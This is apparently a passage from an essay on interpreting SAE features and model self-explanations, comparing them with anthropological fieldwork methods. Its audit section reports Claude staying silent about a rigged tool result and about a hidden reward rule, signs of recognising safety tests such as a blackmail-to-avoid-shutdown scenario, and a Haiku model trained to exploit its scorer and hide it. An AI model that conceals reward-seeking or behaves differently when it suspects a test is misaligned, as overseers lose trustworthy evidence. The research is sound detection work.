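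A frame reveals contrasts only along the dimensions the analyst varies. Conklin's other famous Hanunóo study shows how easily an analyst can miss one. According to Languages of the World's *Hanunoo Color Categories*, Hanunóo has four basic colour terms, which seem to mean black, white, red and green, and hundreds of more specific ones. But the four basic terms also convey whether a thing is wet or dry, fresh or not. The word for "green" applies to a shiny, wet, brown piece of newly cut bamboo. Someone who tested the four words only with painted cards would miss this, because the cards are all dry. Conklin warned, in a passage Appell quotes, that studying colour words through assumed translations "can only lead to confusion".

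Conklin's result encouraged the mistaken belief that languages divide up colours arbitrarily. As Boster recounts, Brent Berlin and Paul Kay asked speakers of 20 languages to pick the best example of each basic colour on a standard chart. The best examples fell into 11 categories and were similar across languages, but people disagreed much more about where one colour ended and the next began, even within a language. "Green" therefore translates the Hanunóo word decently for its best examples but badly for the bamboo. A label written from the passages that activate a feature most strongly also describes best examples, so it could be right about all of them and still leave the feature's boundaries unknown.

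### Triads and pile sorts

In a triad test, people see three items and choose the one most different from the other two. A. Kimball Romney and Roy D'Andrade used it in 1964 to decide between two analyses of English kinship terms. One, by Wallace and Atkins, arranged relatives by generation, which puts "grandfather" closer to "father" than to "grandson". Romney and D'Andrade's own analysis treated "grandfather" and "grandson" as two ends of the same relationship, which makes them similar. They gave 116 high-school students all 56 possible triads of eight male kin terms. Given "grandfather", "father" and "grandson", the students tended to pick "father" as the odd one out, as Romney and D'Andrade had predicted.

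This offered a way round Burling's problem, but Boster points out that the result depends on the wording. With "my grandfather", "my father" and "my grandson", most people pick the grandson as the odd one out. The word "my" makes them think of particular individuals, and two older men have more in common with each other than with a boy.

The third item also affects how similar the other two seem. *Valence as principal dimension of the semantic space in primary progressive aphasia*, a study of word meaning in a form of dementia, gives the example of "cow" and "dolphin", which go together when the third word is "music" but not necessarily when it is "calf". The study therefore uses nearly every pair of words in more than one triad.

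In a pile sort, people group a large set of items by similarity, which takes far less time than judging every triad. Anthropologists came to rely on such similarity judgements, and Boster regrets that this left them with no independent evidence for testing their analyses. Romney and D'Andrade had built their analysis from one kind of evidence and tested it with another, but their successors built theirs directly from the similarity judgements. An analyst who writes a label from 40 passages and then checks it against the same 40 also lacks an independent test.

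For a language model, a rough equivalent is to compare which features are active on different texts. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) compared English sentences with their Russian paraphrases and with unrelated Russian sentences. It scored each pair by dividing the number of features active on both texts by the number active on at least one. Two texts with 22 active features each would score 0.38 if they shared 12 and 0.13 if they shared five. Averaged over the layers of Google's Gemma-3-27B, an English sentence scored 0.39 with its Russian paraphrase and 0.13 with the unrelated sentence. Meaning therefore affects which features are active even when language, script and wording all change.

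This is still a comparison of readings, and it depends on the dictionary that supplies the features. In a stricter triad, the analyst would replace part of the activation for one text with the corresponding part from each of two others, and see which replacement changed the model's output less.

### Categories without names

Pile sorts can also reveal categories that have no name. In *Covert Categories and Folk Taxonomies*, Berlin, Breedlove and Raven (1968) studied plant names among speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language of southern Mexico. For one informant, the Tzeltal word for "tree" covered 194 specific kinds. Several of these were grouped under a word for "oak", but 138 had no named group between them and "tree". If Tzeltal speakers had only the named categories, their trees would form a very long list with little structure.

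While collecting some 10,000 plant specimens, Berlin and colleagues heard informants say that certain plants went together. They then wrote plant names on slips of paper and asked people to pile the most similar ones together. One pile contained five vines: a large gourd, a bottle gourd, a squash, a pumpkin and a perennial squash. The researchers examined this pile in three more ways.

Five plants make ten possible triads. The informant paired the two gourds in three of them, the squash with the pumpkin in three, the perennial squash with the squash in two, and the perennial squash with the pumpkin in two. He never paired a gourd with a squash or pumpkin. He then built a key, a series of two-way splits of the kind botanists use to identify specimens. He first separated hairy vines (the gourds) from spiny ones, then divided the plants by fruit shape, leaf colour and flesh colour. Finally,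 he compared the plants two at a time and named every difference he thought relevant. The gourds matched on five of six properties, while a gourd and a squash or pumpkin matched on two at most. All these tests produced the same two groups, for which Tzeltal has no names.

The informants needed training for these tasks, and Berlin and colleagues acknowledge that some anthropologists distrust trained informants. Harris's worry that ethnographers teach people how to answer applies here, but it is less serious because the tests agreed. It would be hard to teach someone by accident to give matching answers in four formats.

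A labelling pipeline is badly suited to finding covert categories because it always produces a concise phrase, even when no suitable one exists. An analyst could instead follow the Tzeltal procedure and look for a name last. The analyst would sort texts by how strongly the feature responds, change one property at a time to see which changes switch the feature off, and keep the resulting key even if no English word sums it up.

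### The same sentence in two scripts

Changing how a text looks without changing its meaning is usually difficult, since even a careful paraphrase alters the emphasis. Serbian avoids this problem because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one into the other without loss. A Serbian sentence in both scripts is therefore a very good minimal pair for testing any label about meaning, since the label should apply equally to both versions.

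Karne took 300 sentences from FLORES+, a collection of professional translations, with about a third each from news, educational and travel texts. Each sentence appeared in English, Russian, Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote paraphrases in all three languages, and native speakers checked them, correcting 4% of the English ones, 9% of the Russian and 29% of the Serbian. Karne also paired each sentence with an unrelated text of similar length in the same language and script. Karne ran the resulting 3,600 texts through Gemma-3-27B and its Gemma Scope 2 SAEs and recorded the features active on the last token of each.

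Karne tested a feature on a sentence only if the feature fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase. Firing on both suggests that the feature responds to meaning, since the two texts differ in everything else. Karne then fetched each feature's label, written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, from Neuronpedia and had another Claude model discard labels about spelling, formatting or particular languages. At layer 53, near the end of the model, this left 555 features and 1,392 feature-sentence pairs. Karne counted a miss if the feature did not fire on another version of the sentence.

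| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 16 the script made almost no difference. At layer 53 the features missed content in Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as in Latin script, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.23 to 1.48. The ratio was nearly the same with labels from a Gemini model, and also in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. On the unrelated sentences, the layer-53 features did not fire about 95% of the time. They therefore respond to content in all four versions, but less reliably in some than in others.

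Karne suggests that the features work best on the forms that appeared most often in the model's training text. English accounts for over 40% of web pages, Russian for 6–7% and Serbian for less than 0.3%, and people probably write Serbian online more often in Latin script than in Cyrillic. The order of the miss rates fits this explanation, but it remains a guess because the experiment did not vary the training text.

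The comparison between English and Serbian is less reliable than the one between scripts. Karne chose features that fired on an English and a Russian version of the sentence, and the English paraphrase and Russian original closely resemble those versions. As Karne acknowledges, this lowers the miss rates for those two texts and makes the gap to Serbian look larger. The choice gave neither Serbian script an obvious advantage. If anything, the Russian version might have favoured Cyrillic.

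Recording only the last token is a more serious limitation. A feature for mice might fire on the word "mice" in every version but fade by the end of the sentence in one, and the study would count this as a miss. Gemma also splits the same Serbian text into about 15% more tokens in Cyrillic than in Latin. Karne found that this explained only about 3% of the variation in how many features the two scripts shared, but did not repeat the check for the missed features. The study covers three languages, two of them closely related, and tests labels only for Gemma models.

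### Whether the label or the category is narrower

A feature labelled "mice" that misses a Cyrillic sentence about mice could have a bad label, or a good label for a category narrower than the English word, such as mice in scripts the model knows well. Karne looked at 60 missed cases by hand. In 55 of them, the label at least partly described the passages that activated the feature most strongly. The labelled concept was clearly present in 25 of the missed sentences, partly present in 10 and absent from 25.

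These 25 absences change how to interpret a miss. One feature labelled "emergency preparedness" fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands, but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version. Going by the label, it should not have fired on any of them, so the miss is correct and the firing in English and Russian is the error. In such cases the label covers only part of what the feature responds to, and an analyst could have discovered this without the Serbian text.

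When a feature does not activate on text that contains the concept, the feature is narrower than its label suggests, but the model's own category may not be. These SAEs set a feature to zero when its activation falls below a threshold, so a slightly weaker response can look like no response. Another feature may also have activated instead, as Karne points out and as happened with "short" in Chanin and colleagues' SAE.

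An analyst would have to test how Gemma handles the Cyrillic sentence to find out whether the model's own category is narrower. If Gemma answers questions about the mice equally well in both scripts, and relies on the same direction in both, then the gap comes from the SAE. If it answers equally well without relying on the same direction, it has two categories where English has one word. If it does worse in Cyrillic, and raising the feature to its usual level corrects the answers, then the model's own category is narrower. Until someone runs such a test, the safest label states its range, such as "mice, tested in English and Russian".

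### What makes a feature fire and what it does

All the tests so far concern the inputs that make a feature fire. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that a label should also cover what the feature does to the output. In their opening example, a feature fires on text about competition in business and finance, and amplifying it makes the model produce words about war. Together, these two descriptions suggest a feature for "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither description captures alone.

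They tried two ways to describe a feature by its output that needed little compute. In one, they multiplied the feature's direction by the matrix that converts the model's final activation into next-token scores, and listed the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest. This takes a single multiplication but skips the layers between the feature and the output. In the other, they ran 32 short random texts through the model with and without the feature turned up, and listed the tokens whose scores changed most. GPT-4o mini then wrote a label from the tokens listed by either method.

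To test a label, the researchers amplified the feature while the model continued openings such as "I think". They did the same with two randomly chosen features, adjusting the strengths so that all three changed the model's predictions by similar amounts. A judge model then had to pick the set of texts that matched the label, with a 33.3% chance of guessing correctly. For features of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, the main activation that passes from layer to layer, the judge picked the right set 49.2% of the time using labels based on the passages that activated the feature most strongly. With the two kinds of output-based label, it was right 56.5% and 54.9% of the time. On the test of inputs, the passage-based labels did better than the output-based ones. Labels that drew on both kinds of evidence did best overall.

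Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared input-based and output-based labels by hand for 100 features, using labels that had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, the output-based label was more general, for another 23 the labels described different aspects that made sense together, and for 13 they had no clear relation. So even among labels that passed, the description of more than half of the features depended on whether the analyst looked at inputs or outputs.

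Output-based labels can also describe features with no known activating passages. In some Gemma 2 dictionaries, up to 29% of the features never fired on the text Neuronpedia used. The researchers built new inputs from the tokens that such features promote or suppress. These inputs activated 62% of the sampled residual-stream features but only 9% of those from the MLP layers. Most of the successful inputs were a single token after the beginning-of-text marker. This shows that the features can fire, but it is little evidence that the model uses them when processing ordinary prose.

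These methods are also biased, because they describe everything in terms of the model's vocabulary. The researchers expect them to struggle with features that are hard to put into words, such as those for a token's position.

### Controls for steering and ablation

Researchers can intervene on a feature by steering, which raises its activation, or by ablation, which removes its contribution. Ablation is the better test of whether the model relies on a feature, because it tests the feature at its natural strength on text where it fires. It can still give a false negative if another part of the model makes up for the loss.

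In either case, the result means little without a comparison. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared each feature with two others to test whether a label fits its own feature better than its neighbours. All three directions came from the same SAE, so the test could not show that the SAE's directions are special to the model.

An edit of the same size in a random direction is a weak control. In a space of d dimensions, a random direction typically has an overlap of about 1/√d with any given direction. For Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 numbers, this is 1/48. Suppose a later layer reads one direction. An edit of length 10 along that direction changes the reading by 10, while a random edit of the same length changes it by only about 0.2. An edit 60 degrees off the right direction still changes it by 5, roughly 24 times as much as the random edit. A feature can therefore have a much larger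 effect than a random direction and still be a poor match for anything the model uses. This may partly explain why Korznikov and colleagues' restricted SAEs edited the model's behaviour as precisely as ordinary ones.

For a harder control, the analyst subtracts the activations for one ordinary passage from those for another and scales the result to the size of the feature's edit. Activations really vary along such directions, so the model is more likely to respond to them. The analyst can also compare the feature with others that fire on the same tokens, or remove only part of its direction, as Chanin and colleagues did with "short", to find out which part is responsible for the effect.

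### A protocol for one label

Feature 4430 at layer 40 of Gemma-3-27B is a suitable case because its two labels on Neuronpedia differ. Claude Sonnet labelled it "mice" and Gemini labelled it "animals in studies". Karne found that it fires on the English, Russian and Serbian Latin versions of a sentence about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic, but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version. The sentence fits both labels because it is about mice in a study. It also fits a third label, "medical research", which an analyst should add because both labellers may have missed the best description.

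The analyst then writes sentences for which the labels imply different results, changing one word at a time, and records the predictions before testing them. The results in the last column are invented for illustration and cover 50 versions of each sentence, with different verbs and details.

| Sentence | "mice" | "animals in studies" | "medical research" | Fires on (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
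| The mice in the laboratory had stopped eating. | fires | fires | fires | 48 of 50 |
| The mice in the attic had stopped eating. | fires | zero | zero | 3 of 50 |
| The rabbits in the laboratory had stopped eating. | zero | fires | fires | 46 of 50 |
| The volunteers in the laboratory had stopped eating. | zero | zero | fires | 4 of 50 |

The results for the attic mice and the laboratory rabbits both count against the label "mice", and those for the volunteers rule out "medical research". "Animals in studies" fits these results, but it would have failed if the feature had fired on the attic mice or stayed at zero on the rabbits. The analyst should record the feature's activation on every token to avoid mistaking a feature that fires early in the sentence for one that does not fire.

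A simpler explanation is still possible, because the feature might need only an animal and the word "laboratory". The sentence "The rabbits that received the trial vaccine had stopped eating" tests this because it describes a study without using that word. If the feature stays at zero on it, the label "animals in studies" is too broad. The analyst then tries versions that keep the meaning but change the form, including paraphrases and translations into Russian and into Serbian in both scripts. If the feature repeatedly fails to activate on Cyrillic text, the label should say which scripts it covers, and the analyst can ask whether the model's category has the same limit.

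The intervention tests whether Gemma uses the distinction. After "The rabbits in the laboratory had been given the new", the model might put a probability of 0.40 on "drug" or "vaccine" (these figures are also illustrative). The analyst removes the feature wherever it fires, and the probability falls to 0.15. Of 100 control edits of the same size, made from differences between ordinary activations, only one lowers the probability below 0.30. This would support the claim that Gemma relies on the feature here. If removing the feature had no more effect than the control edits, "animals in studies" would still describe where the feature fires, but the analyst would have no evidence that the category is Gemma's own.

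The fall in "drug" and "vaccine" also fits a rival label based on the feature's output, "the next word is a medicine". To separate the two, the analyst adds the feature at its normal strength to a sentence without animals or medicine, such as "She opened the door and saw the". If the model becomes more likely to continue with "cages", "mice" or "rabbits", the rival label is wrong. If it becomes more likely to continue with "pills" or "medicine", and the animal words become no more likely, "animals in studies" describes what activates the feature but not its effect on the output.

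## Asking the model to explain its own features

None of the tests proposed for feature 4430 involves asking Gemma what the feature means. Gemma can generate an answer, and researchers now use such answers alongside labels from outside models. Using the model as an informant raises a problem familiar from fieldwork, where people's explanations of a symbol can differ from how they use it.

The British anthropologist Victor Turner, who studied ritual among the Ndembu of what is now Zambia, therefore distinguished three kinds of meaning. A symbol's exegetical meaning is what people say about it. Its operational meaning is how they use it, and its positional meaning comes from its place among other symbols. One of Turner's examples was the *mudyi*, a tree with milky sap that stands at the centre of a girls' initiation ritual. Ndembu told him that it stood for breast milk and for the bonds among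 relatives on the mother's side. During the ritual, though, women danced around the tree mocking the men, and they kept the girl's own mother out of the circle. Their behaviour expressed conflict as well as the unity that people described to Turner.

An SAE feature has counterparts to all of these. Its exegesis is what the model generates about it. The inputs that activate the feature and the effects of editing it show its operation. Its position is its relation to other features, which can matter a great deal. For example, Gemma's "starts with S" feature does not fire on "short" only because another feature fires there instead.

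Analysts can easily invent positional meanings. *The Interpretation of Ndembu Ritual Action* (1971) criticises Turner for combining a symbol's meanings from many different rituals. Men and women stayed out of each other's cults, and most adults were expert in only one or two types of ritual, so no Ndembu could have had all of those meanings in mind. An SAE feature's neighbours depend on the dictionary, so a description compiled from them may likewise exist only for the analyst.

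### Putting a feature into a question

The simplest way to question a model about a feature needs no extra training. Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024), in *Self-explaining SAE features*, used these steps:

1. Write a prompt that asks for the meaning of the word "X", and begin the answer with "The meaning of the word 'X' is".
2. At an early layer, replace the model's activation for X with the feature's direction, multiplied by a chosen scale.
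3. Let the model finish the sentence.

The answer depends heavily on the scale. The model produces contradictory definitions if the scale is too low, and definitions generic enough to fit almost anything if it is too high, such as that X is a word or phrase for some particular thing. Kharlapenko and colleagues ranked the scales by how closely the activation at the end of the prompt resembled the feature's direction and how strongly the model favoured particular first words for its answer. An analyst can calculate both without knowing what the feature means, which removes the temptation to keep whichever definition sounds best.

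They then checked by hand 100 Gemma 2B features for which another language model had judged that the self-explanations disagreed with the Neuronpedia label. By a lenient standard, only the self-explanation was right for 33 features and only the label for nine. By a stricter standard, the figures were 20 and 21. The standard mattered for cases like a feature that fires most strongly on the word "compile", where Gemma described the broader idea without producing the word. The labels were a weak baseline, because GPT-3.5 had written them from just a few passages.

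Another feature fires on words beginning with "Char". When the prompt asked for a meaning, Gemma sometimes gave definitions that fit "charity" or "charming". A prompt that asked it to repeat X four times worked better for such features. Asking for a meaning presupposes that the feature has one, and a fieldworker who asks what a tree stands for will likewise usually be told that it stands for something.

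### Training a model to describe its own features

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to describe SAE features of the original. They inserted a feature's direction as if it were a token, asked what kinds of input activate the feature, and trained the copy to reproduce the feature's Neuronpedia label. They tested the copy on 1,550 features left out of training.

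Li, Guo and colleagues hypothesized that a model has privileged access to its own workings, so it can be trained to explain itself better than another model can. To test this, they also trained other models to explain Llama 3.1 8B's features, including Llama 3.1 70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters as the 8B model. When another model's activations had a different number of dimensions, they used a linear map to convert the 8B model's feature directions to match. For the 70B model, they tried both a randomly initialized map and one first trained to align the two models' activations on the same text.

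In the table, "label match" is a language model's rating of how closely a description matches the Neuronpedia label. "Feature firing" is the correlation between the feature's actual activity and the activity another model predicts from the description. "Whole activations" is the same correlation when the explainer receives a complete activation from ordinary text instead of a feature's direction. All scores are out of 100.

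| Explainer | Label match | Feature firing | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (same model as the target) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, aligned map | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, random map | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without training, best of five scales | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 |
| Neuronpedia's own labels | 100 | 43.3 | – |

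The aligned 70B model nearly matched the target on features but was far behind it on whole activations. The older Llama 3 8B did as well as the target throughout, so the advantage isn't strictly self-knowledge. Li, Guo and colleagues attribute the advantage to similar activations. A single linear map may not carry over everything a larger model needs.

The label-match column cannot show that a category is native, because it measures agreement with an outside labeller. An explainer that reproduced the labeller's mistakes would score higher than one that corrected them. Harris's complaint about ethnographers who teach informants how to answer applies almost literally here. The other columns are more encouraging. The trained copy's descriptions predicted firing slightly better than the labels it had learned from, though the predicting model was also trained on Neuronpedia labels and might favour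 their wording. On whole activations, even the untrained Llama did better than the trained 70B model, and that ability cannot have come from learning Neuronpedia's labels.

Li, Guo and colleagues also ran two experiments in which the correct answers came from interventions instead of labels. In one, they replaced some of the activations from a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of" with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether the model's answer would change, and to what. In the other, they added a hint such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question and asked the explainer what would happen without it. With Qwen3 8B as the target, a trained copy of Qwen predicted the exact result in 64.0% of the replacement cases and 83.4% of the hint cases. A trained Llama did so in 54.1% and 58.1%, and an untrained Qwen in 5.0% and 8.9%.

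This design greatly reduces the risk of teaching the informant the analyst's categories, since the right answer depends on what Qwen does. It also reveals less about categories, because correctly predicting that the answer will change to "Italy" doesn't identify the distinction behind the change. In the hint experiment, a copy of Qwen might also succeed by working through the question and reaching the same answer, even a mistaken one, without being able to explain it.

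### Answers that need no access

A model can often describe an activation correctly from the text that produced it and the model's own general knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* with questions such as which currency a country uses. One method inserted an activation into a prompt without further training, as Kharlapenko and colleagues did, and another trained a model to answer questions about activations. As a baseline, the same model received only the original text and the question.

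For Llama 3.1 8B, the trained method and the baseline both averaged 64% correct, while the untrained method averaged 38%. For a Mistral model of similar size, the baseline averaged 68%, the trained method 61% and the untrained method 27%. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues also trained a model to recover the original text from the activations. Answers based on the recovered text were about as good as the trained method's on most of the question sets, so a method can appear to read a model's knowledge when it has only recovered the prompt.

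They then tested pairs of models that had learned different facts. The explaining model often fabricated an answer from its own knowledge when it had information that the studied model lacked. Asking where someone called Alice comes from is therefore a useful test only if the studied model has learned an answer that the explainer could not supply. The same caution applies to an outside labeller who writes "mice" after reading passages about mice, although nobody assumes that this labeller has looked inside the model.

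### How natural language autoencoders work

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes activations without a dictionary or feature labels. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models. Each NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, receives a single activation in place of a token and describes it in at most about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.

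If V is the verbaliser, R the reconstructor and h an activation, training tries to reduce the average of

‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The reconstructor learns directly from its errors, while the verbaliser learns by reinforcement to write descriptions that keep those errors small. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the share of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average activation and 1 if it makes no errors. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

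Plain copies of the model produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained both copies on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They prompted Claude to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" where a passage breaks off. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. The summaries' style, short paragraphs with topic headings, remained after later training. An NLA avoids the choices that go into a dictionary, but it first learns what an explanation should contain from another model's summaries.

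During training, the descriptions became more informative on five tests with known answers, though one score rose only from 83% to 86%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five. They also looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. None of these changes made the reconstructions much worse.

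Many specific claims in the descriptions are false. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post from a 2026 research training programme, reports that 64% of the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes were plausible, but only 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so Anthropic's researchers look for repeated themes and try to confirm them by other methods.

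### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian even before the user mentioned vodka, and Claude still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected faulty training data and later found prompts that had been translated into English while their answers were left in the original language. This discovery is good independent evidence that the descriptions reflected something real.

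In another case, the researchers rigged a code tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 in advance, and a separate analysis of SAE features supported this. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive anyone.

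Researchers can also use NLAs to intervene on a model. In a small experiment, Claude's instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Claude nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to Claude's activation. Odd answers became much more common. This suggests that the description had captured something that affected Claude's choice. However, the control, a random direction, was weak, and the original behaviour did not reappear through Anthropic's public interface.

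The most widely reported finding was about whether Claude recognises safety tests. In one test, Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It declined without mentioning any suspicion, but a description included the phrase "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The researchers then took 50 tokens from each of many transcripts and counted a transcript if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. They counted 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, 26% from a standard programming benchmark and under 1% from ordinary use, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

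A reader could also recognise a benchmark from its format, and so could the verbaliser, which is a copy of Claude. Rewriting the tests to look more realistic tended to reduce the count, but it also changed the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a better check, in which they computed a direction from two prompts, one that described a test and one that did not, and added it to Claude's activations. The descriptions then mentioned tests more often, and subtracting the direction made them mention tests less often. The descriptions therefore respond to a change in the activations, although the researchers chose the contrast that defined it. The percentages do not estimate how often Claude takes a situation for a test, since in the blackmail test the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which Claude openly wrote that it suspected one.

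In a separate exercise, researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to conceal this. The model had dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. An AI auditor had to find the motive behind them without seeing the training data. It succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA and in under 3% with other tools. SAE features revealed individual habits but not the motive.

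The NLA had trained only on general text, so the starting summaries could not have supplied the answer. But its verbaliser began as a copy of the altered Haiku, so it might have drawn on what that model had learned rather than on the activation. An auditor looking for a hidden motive can use an answer from either source, but an analyst who wants to know what a particular activation represents needs to know which one it came from.

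### Accurate reconstructions from false descriptions

The reconstruction objective does not by itself favour true descriptions. Suppose that an NLA's descriptions are all true, and that a rule π now swaps "Russian" and "Korean" wherever they occur. A new verbaliser V′ writes π(V(h)), and a new reconstructor R′ reverses the swap before reading the text. Then

R′(V′(h)) = R(π⁻¹(π(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

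The error is exactly the same, although every description that mentions either language is now false. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French would not expose the swap, because both would preserve the false statement. A true description is more likely than a false one only because the two copies start with the ordinary use of words and are penalized for drifting too far from it.

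*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how much the starting summaries matter, using the small model Qwen2.5-7B. The first test added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. Training removed the sentence from all the descriptions within 100 steps, presumably because it used up space and carried no information about the activation. When a love of Carthage was worked into the summaries themselves, only 0.6% of descriptions mentioned the city after 200 steps.

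They then asked Claude to write summaries that were false but related to the passage. An NLA that started from these summaries explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for one that started from normal summaries. But only 0.7% of its claims were plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal NLA, whose share had fallen from 21% during training. Reconstruction therefore removes remarks that are the same for every activation, but it can keep false claims that vary with the input.

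A few correct words may account for most of the reconstruction score. Even the false summaries usually quoted the last token correctly, and an NLA that started from only the final paragraph of the normal summaries, which describes that token, explained 67% of the variance. These experiments used a small model and little data. The Opus 4.6 NLA makes claims that are far more plausible but explains less of the variance, about 61%, so a better reconstruction score does not guarantee more truthful text.

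### Teaching the model a new word

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B and trained only the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it before the first layer. This avoids training a second model to write or read the description. Each of the 2,100 training examples contained a question, a request for the kind of answer named by the new word, and an answer with the intended property, such as being short, flattering or wrong.

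The researchers then asked Gemma for synonyms or a description of the new word, put each one in the request in place of the word, and measured whether Gemma's answers changed in the same way. Across seven properties, the new words closed an average of 92% of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples. Long descriptions closed 83%, and the best single synonyms closed 39%.

The researchers could make little sense of one synonym, "lack", which Gemma offered for a word that produced one-sentence answers. Yet asking for "a lack answer" reduced the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and also shortened those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model. An explanation that seems wrong to a person may therefore still match how a model uses a word, and an analyst who kept only sensible answers would have discarded "lack".

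Other synonyms may be a product of the method, because every new embedding started as a copy of an existing word's. The starting word for short answers was "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. The starting word for answers that overuse "like" was "single", and the synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". These synonyms closed at most 5% of the gap, so Gemma seems to have been defining the starting word. Gemini wrote the long descriptions from Gemma's replies to twelve questions, and may sometimes have described how Gemma was behaving in those replies instead of what Gemma had said about the word.

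Hewitt and colleagues chose the properties themselves, so their experiment tests whether a model can describe a category that someone has just taught it. To adapt the method to an SAE feature, an analyst could turn the feature up and use the model's answers as the training examples. If an unaltered model then gave similar answers when given Gemma's definition of the new word, the definition would describe at least part of what the feature does. A private code like the Russian–Korean swap would fail this test, because the words would have their usual effect on the unaltered model.

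### What would count as real access

Each way of getting a good answer without access calls for a different control.

| Possible source of the answer | Control | Result that would favour access |
|---|---|---|
| Labels used in training | Train two copies on labels with different vocabularies | Both copies put the boundary in the same place |
| The original text | Keep the text the same and change the activation | The answer changes with the activation |
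| The explainer's own knowledge | Give the studied model a fact that the explainer lacks | The answer contains the new fact |
| A code shared with the reconstructor | Give the description to a model that took no part in the training | The description produces the predicted behaviour |
| A habit of always answering | Mix in directions that have no particular effect on the model | The model gives no confident definition for them |

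Passing all of these tests would show that an answer draws on the model's activations, but the answer could still be wrong about how the model uses them. The Kerala farmers knew their herds far better than Harris did, and their account of the calves was still mistaken. A decisive test needs features whose candidate labels fit the same passages but imply different results when an analyst edits the feature. For feature 4430, Gemma would choose between "animals in studies" and "the next word is a medicine" before anyone ran the edit. An outside model, given the same text and a well-aligned copy of the activations, would choose between the same two labels. If Gemma predicted the results more accurately than the outside model over many such features, without training on labels for them, its descriptions would be evidence about its own categories.

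## What label scores and agreement between labellers show

Testing one label by intervention takes dozens of sentences and edits, and public directories hold labels for millions of features. Researchers therefore judge most labels by automatic scores. They can also check whether several labellers agree. A score is evidence for a label only if nothing else in the test reveals the answers. Labellers may also agree because they make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement isn't evidence for the label.

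### Four ways to score a label

The oldest score, simulation, comes from OpenAI's 2023 work on neurons. The scorer receives a label and a passage and predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token. If a is the true activation on a token and p the prediction, the score is their correlation over all tokens, where ā and p̄ are the averages:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 means no linear relation. If a feature's activations on "The laboratory mice slept" are (0, 0, 6, 0) and the scorer predicts (0, 2, 8, 0), the score is about 0.97. The scorer could have made these predictions from the label "mice" or from "animals in studies", so we can't tell from this sentence which label fits the feature better.

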